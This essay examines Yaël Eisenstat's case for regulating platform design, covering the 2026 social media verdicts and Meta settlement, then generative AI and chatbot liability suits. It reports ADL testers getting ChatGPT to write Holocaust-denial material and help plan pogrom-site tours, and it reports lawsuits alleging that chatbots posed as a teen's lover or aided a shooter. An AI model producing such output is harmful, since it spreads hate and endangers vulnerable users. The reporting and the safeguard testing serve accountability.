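The second kind of software matters most to the original argument about democracy, which is a problem for Eisenstat. If Facebook turned off autoplay and made users tap for each post, they would still see the false story about the polling station first. They might see fewer lies because they spent less time on the site, but they would also see fewer accurate notices.

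### Two verdicts and a judge's order

The Los Angeles case was the cleaner test of liability for design. A 20-year-old woman said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict* reported that on 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users. Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta, and found that the companies had acted with malice, according to KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). Punitive damages brought the total to $6 million.

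Google and Meta asked for a new trial, but on 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused, rejecting their First Amendment and Section 230 arguments. According to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026), she reasoned that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content. Eisenstat wants courts to draw this distinction between design and content. It is unclear whether jurors can set aside what a teenager was watching, and Goldman's objection would apply to their verdict.

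The New Mexico jury, which returned its verdict against Meta a day earlier, answered a different question, since the state had sued under its Unfair Practices Act. According to the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, jurors had to count the people under 18 who used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would have stayed away had they known. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. A company can lose such a case over what it said about a product, even if the product itself is legal.

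Eisenstat blurs this difference in her essay. She writes that juries in both places found that the companies' features "intentionally addicted young users", but that was not the question before the New Mexico jury. She also calls Meta "guilty" and the harm proved "beyond a doubt". Both cases were civil trials, which decide liability rather than criminal guilt and use a lower standard of proof. Eisenstat was also close to the New Mexico case. Two colleagues from the New York University centre testified for the state, and investigators modelled their undercover tests on work the centre had done with the *Wall Street Journal*.

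The essay is more persuasive on incentives. Eisenstat argued in 2020 that markets keep rewarding Facebook, and the company's shares rose in 2019 after regulators fined it $5 billion over privacy. On 26 March 2026, after the two verdicts, the shares fell 8 percent. One day's trading is weak evidence, but Eisenstat is probably right that thousands of similar lawsuits would worry investors more than a single fine.

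Eisenstat predicted that the next phase in New Mexico would be "where the rubber will hit the road", because companies would have to start designing for safety. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard evidence without a jury on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. On 6 August he ruled that they were, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to deal with the harm.

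Some of the evidence concerned the kind of software Eisenstat criticizes, which steers users in ways people can object to without judging any post. A 2020 Meta presentation had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. In a 2019 internal study, teenagers made up 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to users it classed as "groomers". An employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80 percent of the connections between adults and minors that broke the company's rules.

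Biedscheid also used an analogy that suits Eisenstat's argument. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* quotes him as comparing the platforms to a factory, the content to its goods and the harm to children to its pollution. But he granted no relief on algorithm design, calling the state's proposals "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable".

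The judge also refused to order changes to infinite scroll and autoplay. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes his explanation that such industry-wide rules need legislative or executive action. An order against Meta alone might unreasonably harm its ability to compete. The order might also conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, since infinite scroll and autoplay directly shape how users see posts.

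This counts against the argument about features, since infinite scroll and autoplay were supposed to be the easy cases. Biedscheid did not say that a statute on them would be unconstitutional, and he held that Section 230 did not block the nuisance claim. Still, one state judge let a jury award damages for design, while another hesitated to order a redesign. An order would put the court in charge of how a feed presents posts, whereas a company that pays damages still decides what to change. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) describes the product design label as a way around both Section 230 and the First Amendment, and Biedscheid seems to have had some of the same concern. Meta and YouTube both said in March that they would appeal, so higher courts may separate design from speech differently.

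### The federal settlement

A larger trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August and ended without a verdict. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey sought roughly $200 billion from Meta, which they accused of deceiving the public about risks, using features that cause compulsive use in minors, and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the main agreement. Meta will pay over ten years, but it will withhold about $5.3 billion unless Google and TikTok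 adopt similar protections and contribute to the fund.

The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default
- no counts of likes or reactions
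- the option of a feed that does not use personalisation

An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and will report on whether the company complies with the settlement. Eisenstat has long asked for this kind of outside scrutiny, though the auditor's job does not include explaining how Meta ranks political posts. The optional feed is the only listed change that directly replaces engagement ranking. It covers teenagers who choose it, and the experiments on adults found that switching to a chronological feed did little to change political attitudes.

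Because Meta agreed to these terms, no court had to decide whether government could have imposed them. Calvert notes the criticism that some of them would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. A settlement can therefore achieve more than a law could, but it binds only the company that signs it, and Meta's obligations expire after ten years. Florida refused to join and plans to go to trial. The deal also leaves in place thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC, a privacy group that has filed a court brief on design features together with Eisenstat's centre.

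### Children and elections

All these American cases were about harm to minors, while Eisenstat's original complaint was about democracy. The difference matters in court as well as for public sympathy. The Los Angeles plaintiff could describe her own injury and call doctors to explain it, and New Mexico could count the teenagers Meta had misled. A citizen whose country has become more hostile has no comparable claim. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* tried to connect recommendations to political violence and lost. The verdicts make it more plausible that courts will treat a platform as a product, but they do not allow anyone to sue over a polarised electorate.

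European law gives regulators more freedom to act on design. In February 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the EU's Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, as well as the personalised recommendation algorithm, which is harder to separate from content. The act also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and civic debate, which is much closer to what Eisenstat asked for in 2020. But the TikTok finding was about compulsive use and users' well-being, especially among children and vulnerable adults.

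## How the argument was applied to AI

Eisenstat was writing about AI before chatbots became popular. *The Real Reason Tech Struggles With Algorithmic Bias*, a 2019 essay in WIRED, discussed systematic errors that software makes at some people's expense. In February 2022, Eisenstat and Nils Gilman of the Berggruen Institute published an essay whose only AI example was also about bias. They mentioned facial recognition that misidentifies people of colour more often than others. Eisenstat has since applied that essay's main argument to AI companies.

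### Tech exceptionalism

Eisenstat and Gilman use "tech exceptionalism" to mean the belief that companies calling themselves "tech" deserve different rules from the rest of private industry. In *The Myth of Tech Exceptionalism*, they criticize a defence they often heard from technology executives, that the industry does more good than harm. They consider this claim unproven, impossible to measure and, above all, irrelevant to whether government should regulate, just as the usefulness of plastics doesn't give chemical companies a right to poison rivers.

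One version of the defence appeals to present benefits. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2021 that cars kill people but create far more value than they destroy, and that social media is similar. Eisenstat and Gilman reply that governments regulate the car industry more heavily than almost any other. The other version appeals to future benefits. Elon Musk argued that humanity could not become a spacefaring civilisation "without major regulatory reform". Since nearly every rule slows a company down, this reasoning counts against regulating any company that promises large enough benefits.

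Eisenstat and Gilman think "tech" describes an attitude to the future more than an industry. Tesla makes cars and Uber runs taxis, but their workers say they work in tech, while workers at Ford and Yellow Cab generally don't. The label helps small companies raise money, because investors value them on revenue they might earn later. It also helps large companies resist regulation. When their essay appeared, Tesla had less than 3 percent of the world car market but was valued at more than Toyota, Volkswagen and five other carmakers combined.

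The reply to Mosseri works, but calling benefits irrelevant goes too far. The Food and Drug Administration, which the essay cites as a proper response to a harmful industry, weighs a drug's benefits against its risks before approving it. Eisenstat and Gilman themselves accept that society has to decide which trade-offs it will tolerate. Their better points are that elected governments should make that decision and that a promise is poor evidence of a benefit. Even if a company is right that its AI may one day help cure cancer, Congress can require it to protect the teenagers who use its chatbot now.

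### ADL on generative AI

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after Eisenstat joined ADL. In 2023, while Eisenstat ran its technology centre, ADL published *Six Pressing Questions We Must Ask About Generative AI*, which concerns systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. The document names no author, so it is better evidence of ADL's position than of Eisenstat's.

On 30 January 2023, ADL investigators asked ChatGPT for an article based on a common claim of Holocaust deniers, that murdering six million people would have been too difficult logistically. ChatGPT wrote the article, refused on 8 February, and produced a similar one on 9 May. The investigators also used Expedia's travel app, which had added ChatGPT, to plan a tour of European pogrom sites and find nearby shops that sold spray paint. The tests showed that safeguards were unreliable in early 2023, but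 did not measure how often ordinary users came across such material.

ADL also warned that generative AI could tailor messages to particular audiences "with unprecedented precision" and so persuade and radicalise people more effectively. This would extend ad targeting by letting campaigns use software to write a different message for every voter. ADL's tests showed that ChatGPT could write propaganda, but did not compare how tailored and untailored versions affected readers. Removing political ads had no measurable effect on attitudes in the 2020 experiment, but chatbots might still persuade voters because, unlike ads, they can answer objections.

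ADL's remedies relied more on content moderation than Eisenstat's TED talk had. It wanted platforms to build moderation systems that could handle large volumes of generated material, and suggested using generative AI to help, citing research in which ChatGPT identified hateful, offensive and toxic content 80 percent as accurately as human annotators. ADL also asked for audits, impact assessments and "some legal accountability for unlawful harms". Like Eisenstat's 2021 proposal on Section 230, that last request would leave out a great deal of propaganda, because it is lawful.

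### Synthetic media in a ranked feed

Eisenstat connected generative AI to the older argument in a November 2023 statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, also written for ADL. Social media companies had already been using AI for years in their recommendation algorithms. Generative AI then made convincing fakes cheap to produce. Once someone posts a fake, Eisenstat wrote, it passes through algorithms "tuned to amplify engaging content, independent of accuracy". Eisenstat called the combination of these fakes, the algorithms and cuts to the companies' safety teams "a perfect storm".

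A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of AI could reinforce each other. Suppose that one false post in a hundred provokes enough reaction for the ranking to spread it widely. Someone who writes five posts by hand has about a 5 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

Someone who generates 500 has a chance of more than 99 percent:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that each post succeeds or fails independently. But the person posting no longer needs to know what makes people angry, because the ranking system identifies the posts that do. Moderators also have a hundred times as many posts to check.

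An honest campaign could use the same method, so the calculation doesn't show that falsehood has an advantage over truth. Eisenstat also made that stronger claim in the statement, writing that it is "widely recognized" that the platforms amplify incendiary content more than truthful content. The feed experiments support the claim about incendiary content much better than the comparison with truthful content.

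Eisenstat gave the Senate two examples of fakes that spread online. In February 2023, a video appeared to show Joe Biden announcing a military draft for the war in Ukraine. The activist Jack Posobiec told viewers it was fake, but only after about 45 seconds. That October, a fabricated video on X showed Jill Biden denouncing her husband's support for Israel, and people kept discussing it after others had identified it as a deepfake. Neither example shows how many people saw the video because a platform's ranking system promoted it.

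Shortly before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The call, one of the best-known fakes of the 2024 election, was close to the kind of voter suppression that Eisenstat's team had wanted to catch in Facebook ads in 2018. But because it reached voters by phone rather than through a feed, no change to Facebook's ranking would have stopped it.

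Eisenstat also warned of the "liar's dividend", in which people who know about deepfakes can dismiss real evidence as fake. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, many people distrusted reports of atrocities against children. Eisenstat wrote that this distrust had already taken hold by the time several sources verified photographs from the Israeli prime minister's office. This harm can occur even when nobody has made a fake, so rules on amplification would do little to prevent it.

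### What Eisenstat asked the Senate to do

Three of the statement's six recommendations concern how companies build AI and make money from it. Eisenstat asked government to explore requiring safeguards before companies release AI systems, such as risk assessments and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Eisenstat also wanted a law requiring AI developers to publish regular transparency reports, and asked lawmakers to examine whether AI business models enable election interference, hate crimes or terrorism.

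The other three concern content or the people who make and see it. Companies would label artificial content and keep records of the harmful AI-generated media they detect. Lawmakers would update the laws on election interference and harassment of election officials to deter people from misusing AI. Schools, companies and civil society groups would teach the public to recognise AI-generated misinformation.

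The interest in transparency and incentives carried over from the TED talk. The emphasis on testing before release was new, and it is a reasonable lesson from social media, where researchers often had to study products that billions of people already used. But the central demand of 2020, legal responsibility for what a company's systems spread, became much weaker. Eisenstat asked lawmakers to "assess" business models but proposed no specific liability and did not mention Section 230. The list also includes none of the ranking changes Eisenstat had urged on Facebook, although the statement acknowledges that labels do not deal with misinformation that recommendation algorithms make worse.

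The milder list may reflect ADL's priorities more than a change in Eisenstat's views. After leaving ADL, Eisenstat continued to treat social media and generative AI together. In March 2024, Eisenstat spoke about AI, democracies and elections at a workshop for college teachers, recorded in CFR's *Societal Implications of AI* (2024). Eisenstat's author note at Just Security describes policy work on social media, AI-powered algorithms and generative AI.

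### AI companies and the promised future

Eisenstat returned to the subject of tech exceptionalism in Barcelona in May 2026, this time criticizing "the AI companies" without naming any. Mobile World Capital quotes Eisenstat as saying, "They promise us a better future to avoid accountability or regulation today." This applies the Noema argument about future benefits to an industry that relies on promises of them even more than social media did.

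The sentence also attributes a motive, which is harder to show. Some AI executives have asked for regulation, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who proposed in May 2023 that the US government license powerful AI systems. But a company can sincerely want rules for future systems and still resist rules for the products it sells now, so its response to rules for current products is a better test of Eisenstat's claim.

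Eisenstat said in the same speech that she uses some AI products but doesn't give them access to her calendar or email. Her reason was that companies offering free services use people's data to sell targeting tools, which also deliver political messages. That concern applies directly to an AI assistant that shows ads, but less well to one funded by subscriptions.

The Noema essay, the Senate statement and the published remarks from Barcelona don't discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer correct or shut down a very capable AI system. This omission doesn't show whether Eisenstat thinks the risk is serious, remote or outside her expertise.

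### When the company's system writes the words

Chatbots make it hard to separate what a user posts from what the platform does with it, because the company's own system produces the words. Each reply also usually goes to only one person, so there is no amplification to limit. Most of the legal arguments about this come from people other than Eisenstat.

Section 230 covers only other people's content. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" for content that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan (2025), in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation*, that an AI system often keeps its immunity when it pulls quotations or snippets from other sources, as a search engine does. But she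 said a chatbot's new and personalised text looks much more like authorship.

The user's role in producing a chatbot's output complicates this. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) concludes that neither the user nor the chatbot is the sole speaker. Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, finds it hard to justify blaming the company if someone deliberately gets round reasonable safeguards to produce a libel. But the law professor Eugene Volokh warned that if the law treated the chatbot as a separate speaker, the libelled person would have nobody to sue.

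In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230 altogether, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill. Reason opposes a blanket exclusion because some companies, especially small ones, would withdraw useful tools to avoid the legal risk. As of October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers generative AI.

Eisenstat's argument is in one way easier to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot company can be held responsible for its own acts without anyone having to separate hosting from recommending. But Eisenstat wanted to regulate those acts without judging what anyone said. That is harder with chatbots, because when one encourages a teenager to harm himself, its words are a large part of the harm.

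### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and supplied it with computing services.

Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to proceed in May 2025. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned flaws in the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas in its output. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and reporting tools. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Her distinction between design and ideas is close to the one Eisenstat wants courts to draw. Chambers'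 *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as applying the courts' approach in social media cases to chatbots.

Part of the business argument also applied to chatbots. Garcia alleged that the defendants used Sewell's data to hold his attention and collect more data for their AI models. If that is true, a chatbot company can have a reason to maximise engagement even without selling ads.

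In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman repeats his objection from social media cases that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The objection is stronger here because, although a missing age check doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes, Garcia also complained that the chatbot presented itself as a real person and a lover, which it did through what it wrote. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment barred government from requiring age checks online, but that argument is weaker now because the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law in June 2025 requiring them on pornographic sites.

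The defendants claimed that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She relied partly on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform leaves the decision to AI. Goldman thinks Conway's position is plainly wrong because words strung together are speech, and the only real question is whose speech they are.

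FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that if the First Amendment did not protect AI output, government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems may give people. This is a serious concern for democracy, because a government with that power could stop chatbots from criticising it. But Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, expects that full First Amendment protection would defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence.

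Legislators have tried both narrow rules and broad liability. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that California passed a law in October 2025 requiring chatbot operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content, and that a Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI systems generally. The California law depends on what a chatbot says, but it addresses a specific danger and does not restrict political opinions.

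In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The settlements did not resolve whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech, or how to prove that a chatbot caused a death. In a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death and says it directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

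A later case concerns how far a chatbot company is responsible for what a user does to other people. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 attack at Florida State University in which her husband died. OpenAI responded that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.
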